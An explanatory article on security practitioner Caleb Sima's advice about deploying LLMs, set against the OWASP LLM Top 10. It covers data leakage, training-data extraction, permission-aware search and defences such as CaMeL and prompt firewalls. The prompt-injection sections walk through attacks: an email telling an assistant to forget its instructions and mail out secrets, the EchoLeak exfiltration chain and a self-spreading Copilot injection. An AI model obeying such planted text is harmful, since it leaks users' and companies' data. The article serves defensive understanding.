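# Caleb Sima on the security risks of deploying large language models

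## Who Caleb Sima is, and the OWASP list used for comparison

Caleb Sima is a computer security practitioner and investor who has spoken and advised since 2023 on what can go wrong when companies use large language models (LLMs). An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, search internal documents, write code and do routine tasks, and most of these uses open a new route to the company's data or systems. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, usually has to judge how serious that is. Sima has been a CISO and addresses most of his advice to current CISOs.

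Many of those people also work from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a community-written list of ten main security risks in software built on language models. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community run by a US non-profit foundation. Its list covers much of the same ground as Sima's advice, so it is a convenient standard for assessing that advice.

### Career and interests

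Before LLMs, Sima worked in application security, finding and preventing flaws in the software that companies write. He founded SPI Dynamics, an early web application security company, which HP bought in 2007. Guy Podjarny, who worked for a rival and later founded the security company Snyk, interviewed Sima for the AI Native Dev Podcast's *Does AI Generate Secure Code?*. The two still disagreed about who had won. Sima draws on this background to explain new problems through old ones. In prompt injection, text that a model is given to process makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Sima describes this as a new case of SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

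Sima later held two jobs on the buyer's side of the security market. He was security CTO at Databricks, a data analytics and machine learning company, where he built the security team from nothing, according to SC Media's *Caleb Sima*. He then became chief security officer at the online brokerage Robinhood. He ran security there while the company grew from a $5.6 billion valuation to a $40 billion stock market listing, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Caleb Sima*.

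After leaving Robinhood, Sima studied LLMs more or less full-time, "nine-to-four, almost like a job". Still, he said in 2023, "I am by far not an AI expert", and when an interviewer asked whether "open source" models come with their training data, he said he did not know. His account of how security departments behave seems to deserve more weight than his account of how models work inside, which needs checking against research.

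That same year the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that writes security guidance for cloud computing, asked Sima to lead its work on AI. He recalled protesting that he had been learning about AI for only three months. Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced on 20 July that he would chair its AI Safety Initiative and develop the organisation's AI strategy and guidance for companies. Later publications include Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (2024), which defines the assets, life-cycle phases and risks of an LLM system so that people in the industry use the same words for them.

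Sima appears still to chair the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *AI Safety Initiative*, though what the post involves has become less clear. The initiative's page listed him as chair in June 2026. By then, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) had launched a separate non-profit, the CSAI Foundation, which it called the "next evolution" of the initiative. The launch announcement does not mention Sima, but the CSA profile still listed him as chair after the launch.

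Sima also co-hosts the AI Security Podcast with Ashish Rajan, which was still releasing episodes in April 2026, and leads the venture studio WhiteRabbit, according to The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Beyond the Hype*. A venture studio helps founders start companies and takes a stake in them. WhiteRabbit, founded in 2024, works only with cybersecurity companies. Fundable's *WhiteRabbit Ventures* lists two investments: Spectrum Security, which automates threat detection, and Helmet Security, which protects the connections between AI systems. FinTech Global's *WhiteRabbit Ventures* reports that Spectrum raised a total of $19 million from all investors and Helmet raised $9 million.

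Sima backs security companies, including one that sells protection for AI, so he stands to gain when CISOs buy such products. This is a reason to be careful when he recommends a type of product. It matters less when he tells CISOs that a popular fear is overblown, because he doesn't stand to gain sales from that advice.

### The comparison with cloud computing

Sima often compares AI to the cloud, the computing power and storage that companies rent from providers such as Amazon. In 2023 he recalled that when the cloud arrived, security people asked what it meant, whose jobs it would take, how to secure it and what to tell the board. He said they were asking the same questions about AI, but he expected the change to be "much, much bigger". CSA had started its initiative because its members wanted the kind of help with AI that they had once wanted with the cloud.

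A flat ban on LLMs will probably not last. Sima took it as settled that companies would run them internally, because the productivity gain would be too large to refuse. He was less sure about timing. The field moved so fast in 2023 that he compared learning it to standing on quicksand, and told people that starting six months later might even be an advantage. His own technical statements from that period may also be out of date.

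The comparison fits less well on trust. Sima told the AI Native Dev Podcast that he had not trusted Amazon's cloud at first, but came to trust it after seeing it cope with problems over the years. He thought AI needed the same test of time, and accountability as well. A senior engineer who does bad work can lose the job. Podjarny thought AI systems obviously faced nothing comparable, and that it was still an open question how far the companies behind the models would answer for them.

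LLMs are also less predictable than the machines companies are used to. Podjarny gave the example of a security scanner that finds a flaw on nine runs out of ten and misses it on the tenth, so a team may believe the flaw is gone. Sima agreed that most teams would find such a scanner unacceptable on its own, but thought they might accept it alongside a conventional scanner if it also caught flaws the conventional one could not. His general rule was to let LLMs build, configure and manage systems that behave consistently, but that "asking LLM to be the system itself is a mistake".

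### The parts of an LLM application

Companies usually give users an application built around a model rather than the model itself, and most of the risks lie in how the parts of that application interact. For example, an employee might ask an internal assistant how to claim back a train fare.

The developer has already written a set of instructions, called the system prompt, which the employee does not see. It might tell the model to answer briefly and rely only on company documents. When the question comes in, the application searches the company's files for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search commonly uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The application computes an embedding for the question too, then picks the passages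 whose embeddings are closest to it.

Next the application joins the instructions, the passages and the question into one text and sends it to the model, which continues the text with an answer. If the assistant can also act, the text includes descriptions of tools, such as one that files an expense claim. The model may then write a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A system in which the model chooses and carries out actions this way, often over many steps, is an agent. Podjarny estimates that a single job may take ten calls to the model.

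Security people distinguish the channel that carries commands (the control plane) from the channel that carries the material those commands act on (the data plane). Sima's central technical point is that an LLM has only one channel. The developer's instructions, the employee's question and the fetched passages all reach it as a single string of tokens, and any labels the developer adds to mark the parts are tokens in that same string.

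This gives an attacker several ways in. They can type into the application's input box or, without ever using the application, plant text in something it fetches, such as a wiki page, an email, a web page, or the hidden properties of an image file. The model, its training data, and the tools may also come from other companies, and someone may have tampered with any of them earlier. If the application passes the model's answer to a web browser or another program without checking it, text that the attacker influenced may run as code. The harm depends mostly on what the application can reach. An assistant that can only display text may mislead the employee, whereas one with access to the payment system may pay the attacker.

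### Sima's first question to a CISO

In the 2023 interview, Sima began his advice by asking where the company was using LLMs. He saw three possibilities: employees may be sending data to an outside chatbot such as ChatGPT, the company may be building an LLM into a product for its customers, or it may be running an internal assistant that draws on private company data. Doing all three at once was "pretty rare" then. By the time of the Podjarny interview, Sima was saying that every enterprise was building its own LLM search.

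When employees use an outside chatbot, the company has not built an application, so it has no instructions, document stores or tools of its own for an attacker to target. The risk is in what employees send out and what the provider does with it. Sima considered this the worry CISOs discussed most, but a low risk, a judgement that others dispute. The controls are mostly administrative: policies, contracts with the provider, and blocking.

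By contrast, a feature in a customer product lets strangers type whatever they like into the company's software, as often as they like. The company pays for the computing and is responsible for what the feature tells customers. An attacker can do far more with a tool that looks up orders and issues refunds than with one that tidies up product descriptions, even if both run on the same model.

An internal assistant has fewer and better-known users, but it can reach the company's most sensitive files. Sima's concern therefore shifts to access, such as whether the assistant will show a junior engineer something that only the finance team should see. He also expected planted documents to matter more here, because a false statement has more influence in a small collection than in the enormous body of text behind a public model.

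The question is a good starting point because it stops a CISO from spending money on the wrong problem. But Sima sorted deployments by who uses them and what data they hold, and in 2023 he did not ask whether the system can act. An internal assistant that searches email and one that also sends it fall into the same class under his scheme, though their risks are very different. Sima discussed that difference in later interviews.

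### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP sorts by type of flaw instead. The table lists the ten entries in the 2025 edition and the place of each in the edition that replaced it.

| 2025 number | Entry | What goes wrong | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes confidential or regulated data to people who should not have it | 2 |
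| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Attackers tamper with models, datasets or software that the company takes from others | 4 |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Attackers plant content in training data or a document store to change what the model says or does | 5 |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | The application passes the model's output to other software without checking it | 10 |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 3 |
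| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Users extract the developer's hidden instructions, which may contain secrets | 8, renamed Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer behind RAG let attackers steer results or infer other people's data | 9 |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | The model produces false statements credible enough for people or software to act on | 7 |
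| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts the service, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model | 6 |

Volunteers write the list. OWASP (2024) described the process for the 2025 edition as brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. It reported that the project had more than 500 experts and a wider community of over 5,500 members. Like Sima, the project has commercial ties. Its first sponsors included Lakera, HiddenLayer, Prompt Security and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell AI security products. The list is still widely respected, and CSA organises some of its own advice around it. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025) matches each entry with CSA's recommended defences.

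The first edition of the OWASP list came out in 2023 and was still current in July 2024. That month, Sima and Rajan devoted an episode of their AI Cybersecurity Podcast, *Exploring Top AI Security Frameworks*, to comparing the list with frameworks from Databricks, Google and the US standards institute NIST. The 2025 edition dropped model theft as a separate entry and added entries on system prompts and on embeddings, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

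OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. It keeps all ten categories but renumbers eight of them, so a category number is now ambiguous without the year. For example, LLM03 was supply chain in 2025 but is excessive agency in 2026. The ranking method also changed. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote now counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

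The vote and the incident data disagreed most usefully on misinformation and prompt injection. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger or companies kept successful attacks to themselves. The incident data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and prompt injection's first place still rests on expert judgement, as it did in 2025.

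The two sources agreed most clearly on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third as companies gave models more tools. OWASP had already published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The LLM list now covers the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers systems in which the model acts with its own tools and memory. A company whose assistant searches documents and sends email needs to consult both lists.

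## Confidential data in outside chatbots and company search assistants

Sima thinks CISOs worry too much about staff pasting confidential data into outside chatbots. He expects more trouble from internal assistants that show staff files they aren't authorized to open.

### The argument that pasted secrets are a low risk

Fear that workers would paste confidential data into chatbots was already common in 2023. According to the security training company KnowBe4, the data security software company Cyberhaven had blocked 4.2% of the 1.6 million workers at its client companies when they tried to put data into ChatGPT. The material included client data and source code.

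In his interview that year, Sima described CISOs banning ChatGPT outright for fear that an employee would paste in confidential data, OpenAI would keep it and train a later model on it, and an attacker would then get that model to repeat it. Sima thought this scenario failed at the last step. He said many people imagine an LLM as a data store that returns whatever was put in, whereas it generates text by predicting the next word. He wished "good luck" to any attacker trying to extract a single social security number that had been sent to OpenAI. He called the issue overhyped and said employees gave away more through Google searches, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the messaging service Slack.

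LLMs work by prediction, as Sima says, but a model can store a record by learning to predict it. Suppose the training text contains a person's name followed by a nine-digit number. If the model produces one digit at a time, the probability of producing the whole number is the product of the nine digits' probabilities. If training taught the model nothing about this number, each digit has a probability of about 0.1, and the whole number has a probability of about one in a billion. If training raised each digit's probability to 0.9, the model would produce the whole number about 39% of the time. The risk therefore depends on how far training raises those probabilities, which researchers have to measure by experiment.

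### What researchers have extracted

Later in 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested ChatGPT itself in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind it, to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model sometimes began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200 in fees, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of public web text. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9% contained real details that the model had memorised. The same model had looked safe under ordinary prompts, when only 0.02% of its output matched the web text.

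So LLMs can give back their training data. The study does less to undermine Sima's narrower claim that an attacker can't get a particular secret, because Nasr and colleagues took whatever came out and could not ask for a chosen person's number. The text also seems to have come from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which mostly uses web pages. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

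Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract specific books from four commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and asking for an exact continuation. After they bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% without a bypass. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4.0%. Across eleven books in copyright, though, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

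The most likely reason for the difference is repetition. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, whereas a pasted memo may appear in the training data only once. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested the effect of repetition directly in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small models, which means they took models that were already trained and trained them further on a smaller set of data. They included email addresses and phone numbers in that data, each between one and 50 times. They gave each model the words that came just before an address or number and checked whether it appeared in the output.

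In two models, at least half the secrets could be extracted once they had appeared ten times. A third model needed 50 repeats, and the fourth never reached half. The fourth had been pre-trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence. When Noor and colleagues used the same method in fine-tuning, they recovered nothing from any of the models, even at 50 repeats. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that extraction increases with model size as well as with repetition. Commercial models are far larger than these four, so they may need fewer repeats.

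Two other results fit Sima's view less well. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recovered API keys from three deployed systems, using only the text output that an ordinary customer would see. API keys are the passwords that programs use to reach online services. They are short random strings, much like the specific data that Sima thought extremely hard to extract. But the attack looks for any key in a given service's format, and many such keys have leaked in public code. An attacker cannot use it to get a particular company's key.

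The other result concerns a social security number, Sima's own example. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes recovering one from the smallest version of GPT-2, even after training with differential privacy. But the attacker in that study could tamper with the training, which very few outsiders could do at a commercial provider. The model also has only 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

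Some of the evidence supports Sima. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined reported leaks of personal data in 32 languages and found that clues in the prompt explained most of them. For example, a model given a person's name and employer can often guess their work email address even if the address wasn't in its training data. Such clues don't explain the leaks found by Nasr and colleagues, whose prompt was one repeated word, or leaks of random keys, which can't be guessed from context.

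Sima therefore still seems right about a number that one employee pastes once, but his argument is weaker for information that staff paste repeatedly, such as a client's details in hundreds of support tickets. A provider also can't rule out leaks with a single test, because *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that some email addresses became extractable only after later training on other text.

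### Leaks that need no extraction

The provider also stores the conversation, which creates a risk that doesn't depend on how LLMs generate text. Anyone who gets access to the record can read the secret exactly as the employee typed it. A thief might break into the provider's systems, a court might order the provider to hand over its logs, or the employee might share a link to the chat.

eSecurity Planet's *Viral AI Caricatures Highlight Shadow AI Dangers* points out that someone who takes over an employee's account can read its whole prompt history. Hoodline (2026) describes browser extensions that copy text from chat windows and send it to outside servers. Opting out of having chats used for training does not stop such extensions, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance advises people not to treat the opt-out as a failsafe. The law firm Clark Hill warns that putting a customer's data into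 ChatGPT may break a contract with that customer, even if nobody steals the data.

Sima's comparison with Google and Slack partly addresses this concern, since those services keep records too. On that view, a chatbot provider is one more outside company holding the firm's data and needs the same checks as the others. But he gave no figures for how much data leaks through each service, and people may paste a whole document into a chatbot, while they type only a few words into a search box.

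### Whether to ban chatbots

A ban would be hard to defend if extraction were the only danger, because it would take away a useful tool and leave the search boxes and Slack channels open. The stored records are a better reason for restrictions, but a ban may not keep data out of them. Beech Horn, a software architect, told the news site Salesforce Ben that staff whose company doesn't provide adequate AI tools are "bringing their own". The data then goes into personal accounts, where the company has no contract with the provider and can't see what staff paste.

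Most firms are probably better off with a company account whose contract bars the provider from training on their data and limits how long it keeps that data. Staff still need a rule against pasting in passwords, keys or clients' data. A firm that handles state secrets or medical records might reasonably block outside chatbots and run its own.

Sima has also warned against moving slowly. The June 2026 CISO Series newsletter *There's Nothing an LLM Can Screw Up That the Cloud Didn't Do First* reports his remark that attackers don't wait for procurement cycles, the months a company spends choosing and buying a product. The newsletter adds that security leaders who got ahead of the cloud became the first CISOs, while those who kept saying no became bottlenecks. This is an argument against keeping a ban in place until the ideal product arrives. Sima invests in security companies, which could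 benefit if customers bought sooner.

### When a junior engineer asks for the salaries

Sima's second case is an assistant that searches the company's own files. In 2023 he imagined an engineer asking it for everyone's salary, and wondered what would make the model refuse. His answer, given later on the AI Native Dev Podcast, was to make sure the model never has the data.

A company search assistant can become what security people call a confused deputy, a program with broad access rights that someone without those rights can exploit. The assistant may run under an account that can read every file so that it can serve the whole company. An engineer who isn't allowed to open the salary file could then get its contents by asking the assistant.

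Sima's rule is that the requester's permissions must determine which data the system can access for them. Neither the model nor the software that runs it should have privileged access of its own. If either does, only an instruction in the system prompt protects the salary file, and prompt injection can bypass that instruction.

The rule is practical with RAG. Suppose the engineer asks, "What does everyone on the platform team earn?", and the answer is in a spreadsheet that only HR and finance can open. The application stores each passage with a list of the groups that may read its source file, and the login identifies the person asking as a member of engineering. The application searches only the passages engineers can read, so it excludes the spreadsheet even if that would have been the closest match. The model might instead receive a general page about how the company sets pay, and answer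 from that.

The engineer can't get the figures by rewording the question or claiming to be the finance director, because the application takes the user's identity from the login. When someone in finance asks the same question, the search includes the spreadsheet and the model answers with the figures. The company has to keep the stored permission lists up to date, so that when HR withdraws someone's access to a file, the assistant's copy changes too.

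If the company has fine-tuned a model on all its files, including the spreadsheet, training has made small changes throughout the model's parameters. No particular part of them holds the spreadsheet, so the company has nothing to attach a permission to, and the engineer and the finance director use the same model. The application can tell the model who is asking and instruct it to withhold salaries from engineers, but the model may not follow that instruction. Sima said of such data that "it's retrievable in the brain. It's just how do you ask?" He saw no way to restrict it. A company could train a separate model for each group, but people change groups all the time, and removing one file would require retraining.

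This seems to conflict with his view that a secret in ChatGPT's training data was almost impossible to extract. Repetition and scale can explain the difference. Last quarter's revenue may appear in dozens of a company's documents, and the fine-tuning data is small. An employee also knows roughly what words surround the figure, as the attacker did in the tests by Noor and colleagues. A stranger looking for one number among everything OpenAI trains on has none of these advantages. The difficulty of extracting a salary that appears in a single spreadsheet is somewhere in between, and a company would be unwise to assume the model hasn't learned it.

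### When people already have too much access

Applying each user's permissions to a search assistant protects confidential data only if those permissions are right, and in most companies they are far too generous. Techstrong TV's *Agentic AI is Forcing a Reckoning in Enterprise Permissions* (2026) describes a study by the security companies Oso and Cyera, which found that users never use 96% of their permissions. An engineer may have had access to an old finance folder for years without knowing it exists, but a search assistant that correctly applies the engineer's permissions will find it at once.

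Sima and Rajan discussed this with Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, in *The AI AuthZ Problem*, a June 2026 episode of the AI Security Podcast. "AuthZ" is short for authorization, the decision about what a user or program may do once it has logged in. Neray was mainly concerned with agents. An agent that takes on its user's permissions also gets the ones the user doesn't need, and it works at machine speed without a person's judgement. Most employees never explore everything they could open, but an agent might while looking for a way to finish its task.

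The alternative is to give each agent its own account, with only the access its task requires. Neray warned that this brings its own complexity. According to Strike Graph's *Okta's Identity Chief*, the systems the agent calls can no longer identify the person it is working for, so they can't limit it to what that person may see. If one such account serves a hundred people, it has to hold the access that all of them need, which recreates the confused deputy problem. Companies also forget about such accounts. In the Salesloft Drift breach, access tokens that stayed active for months after anyone needed them led to the compromise of more than 700 organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

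Combining the two seems best, so that an agent can open a file only if both its task and the person's own permissions allow it. An expenses agent working for the engineer could then read the travel policy but not the forgotten finance folder. Someone still has to define what each task needs, and Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto* argues that companies never managed this even for people. It also criticizes the opposite failure, in which agents are so locked down that they are useless.

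Neray and Sima agree that the limits must be enforced outside the model. Oso's *AI Agent Security* argues that a model interprets a prompt but nothing enforces it, so the only sure protection is to deny access. Oso sells software that does this and sponsored the podcast episode, but the argument doesn't depend on Oso's word because it follows from the fact that a model receives instructions and data through a single channel.

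Sima's rule also doesn't cover who receives the answer. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which the software checked the user's permissions when it fetched files but not where it sent the output, so an attacker's email could make it send the data to an outside address. Even without an attacker, if the finance director asks for the salaries in a shared channel, the assistant may correctly fetch them and then show them to everyone there. In a shared space, the assistant should use only information that everyone there is allowed to see.

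### How OWASP covers the two cases

The 2025 OWASP list puts both of Sima's cases under LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure. The security company Fortra summarises the entry as covering personal details, proprietary algorithms and business data. OWASP also warns that what users type in may later appear in a model's output, which is the scenario Sima calls overhyped. Its advice includes cleaning data before training, letting users opt out and restricting access to sensitive data. This is sensible, but OWASP doesn't say which of the two cases a CISO should deal with first. Sima does, and his order seems right for a company about to launch an internal assistant.

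LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, comes closer to his rule. It recommends document stores that check permissions, and warns that when several groups share a store, one group's search may return another group's data. It also covers a risk Sima did not raise in either interview, that attackers can sometimes reconstruct parts of a text from its embedding, so a company has to guard the search index as carefully as the files. But LLM08 applies only to search that uses embeddings. If the assistant looks up salaries by querying the payroll database directly, the engineer's permissions matter just as much, and the relevant advice is in LLM02 and LLM06, Excessive Agency.

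## An assistant that reads email and can act

If an assistant that searches a company's files can also send email, it might send information to a stranger as well as show it to the wrong employee. On the AI Native Dev Podcast, Podjarny described an employee asking an assistant to summarise the day's mail. One message is from an attacker, who tells the assistant to forget its earlier instructions and send every secret it knows to a certain address. The assistant should summarise that sentence like any other, but it may obey it. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the assistant only through something it reads.

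Sima called prompt injection social engineering for AI, since the attacker talks the model into misbehaving much as a con artist would a person. Because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel, he treats every email it reads as part of the control plane. Even if the developer labels the emails as data, an attacker can write inside one that the data has ended, and the model can use only the wording to determine whether that is true.

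An executive assistant is useful because it reads incoming messages, makes decisions and acts on them, but anyone who sends it a message has a chance to influence those decisions. Sima thought this risk was serious enough to limit what companies could do with LLMs. According to the notes to Jeremy Snyder's podcast *Caleb Sima of WhiteRabbit*, Sima ranked prompt injection as the most likely and most damaging threat to AI systems, ahead of data poisoning.

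### What SQL injection predicts

Sima knew the problem from web security. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a database command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'
```

A visitor who types `Smith' OR '1'='1` instead of a name changes the command itself:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's orders. Cross-site scripting works the same way in a browser. An attacker posts a comment containing code, and other visitors' browsers run it as if it belonged to the page.

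Sima inferred from this that attackers would reach LLMs by all the routes they had used against databases and browsers. One is the stored attack, in which the attacker leaves text somewhere and waits for an application to pick it up. He pointed out that he and Podjarny could even attack a model by talking on their podcast, because some application would probably transcribe it and feed the text to an LLM.

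Later attacks fit the prediction well. In an April 2026 episode of the AI Security Podcast, the Google researcher Elie Bursztein described a malicious calendar invitation that made an AI agent carry out unauthorised commands, even though no one had clicked on the invitation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports another attack, which Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot alter the document a user was drafting and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could infect others.

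### Where the comparison fails

SQL injection has a proper repair, the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command first and receives the name separately. It only compares whatever the visitor types with the names it has stored, so the attack above becomes a search for a customer with that text as a name.

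Podjarny observed that natural language does not separate commands from data, because both use the same words. Sima agreed, and had already acknowledged that nobody had found a real mitigation.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since argued that the comparison is dangerous. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many people with web security experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. They therefore expect a complete fix, which he thinks may never exist. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking, but with an LLM they can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage. He advises companies that can't tolerate the remaining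 risk not to use an LLM for that job.

The main criticism does not apply to Sima, since he used the comparison to find where attacks could enter and admitted that the fix was missing. The comparison may still have shaped his advice, because he recommends a filter that looks for attacks, a familiar approach in web security. David C, however, warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

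Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, made a similar argument using the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Phone companies eventually moved the tones to a separate channel. Schneier doubted that LLMs would have such a clean solution, because people want a model to change its behavior in response to what it reads. An employee who tells an assistant to "do what Julia asks in her email" wants the assistant to treat Julia's text as a command.

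### Choosing the actions before reading the mail

Sima's first defence is to keep the choice of action separate from the untrusted text. He advised against passing a request straight to a model that can both read and send mail. Reading mail should be its own action that returns material to work on, and that material should not determine what happens next. He called this good hygiene but very difficult to do.

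Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed a way to do it with two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the actions but never sees the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turns the idea into a working system. The privileged model writes a short program before anything opens the mail. If the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail to go to Sam, it might write:

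```python
mail = read_todays_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", mail)
send_email(to="sam@example.com", body=summary)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the malicious email. The email may trick that model into writing nonsense in the summary, but the model cannot add a second `send_email` line. CaMeL fixes the structure of the assistant's actions before the untrusted text comes in, as a parameterised query does for a database command.

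The protection has gaps. Sam may receive a false summary, or one containing secrets from other messages. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to whatever address an email gives, the attacker can supply the address. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from, and a company can set rules on which data may go to which recipients, but someone has to write those rules correctly.

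It also makes assistants less useful, since a program written in advance can't easily respond to what the mail contains. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. On different tasks, where the researchers planted malicious instructions, it cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

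All the attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to another, and the second agent trusted those instructions. When Peters-Gill and colleagues also separated instructions from data in these handovers, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

Other tests had broadly similar results. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, though it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear security gain from a simplified CaMeL-style control, but that result applies only to the simplified version. Sima's first defence is probably the strongest of the four for companies that can accept the loss of usefulness, and more capable models seem to lose less.

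### Having one model rewrite the text for another

The second defence is to have one LLM rewrite the incoming text before another acts on it. Sima thought this made attacks much harder, because the attacker would have to fool two models. Podjarny thought the difficulty would grow exponentially.

In the email example, the first model might turn the attacker's order into a harmless report that the sender wants confidential files. But a good rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, so the model might instead pass on the order in clearer words. Unlike the privileged model in CaMeL, the second model still reads text that the attacker influenced. Willison (2025) quotes an argument that separate models simply double the attack surface, the number of places an attacker can target.

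Suppose each model fails on one malicious email in ten. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one email in a hundred, and an attacker who sent a hundred different emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The failures are unlikely to be independent, since many models are trained on similar text and may make the same mistakes. Rewriting is better treated as a way to slow an attacker down.

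### Putting the firewall at the router

A prompt firewall is a filter that inspects text for signs of injection. Amazon, Microsoft and several start-ups sell them. Sima said a prompt firewall belongs at the router, the point that all calls to the model pass through. Many developers would instead place it at the box where the user types, as they might for a web form.

In the malicious email example, the employee types only a harmless request to summarise the mail, so a filter at the input box finds nothing. The attacker's text arrives later, when the application fetches the messages and sends them to the model. A filter at the router also inspects that call, and any later call that includes the properties of an attached file. Podjarny added that a developer who fully understood the system might exempt some calls from inspection, but Sima doubted that anyone could know all the prompts in a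 system of any complexity.

He is right about where to put the filter, but it still has to recognise the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. They bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

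Filters showed the same weakness in tests by Ma and colleagues. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every attack in a fixed set on the small model GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt. The figure rose to 54.2% on tasks where the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. Many people would want to use an email assistant this way. PIGuard also removed harmless material, and the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

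A real product had a similar failure. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. An attacker could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email, without the victim clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier and then the software that removed suspicious links. An image that loaded automatically then sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams address that the browser trusted.

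A prompt firewall is still worth having as one layer of defence, since it stops crude attacks and records attempts. But buying one isn't a good reason for a company to give an assistant more power. Sima's investments are also more relevant to this defence than to any other.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Sima's last defence is to limit permissions. His rule for the salary search is that the assistant gets only the rights of the person asking. This helps less with email, because an assistant with the employee's rights can read their entire mailbox and write to anyone, which is all an attacker needs.

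The limit therefore has to apply to the actions. Podjarny suggested letting the assistant write only to certain addresses, which would leave the attacker in the example with nowhere to send the secrets. David C recommends a broader rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from the employee's account, so under this rule the assistant couldn't either while reading a stranger's message.

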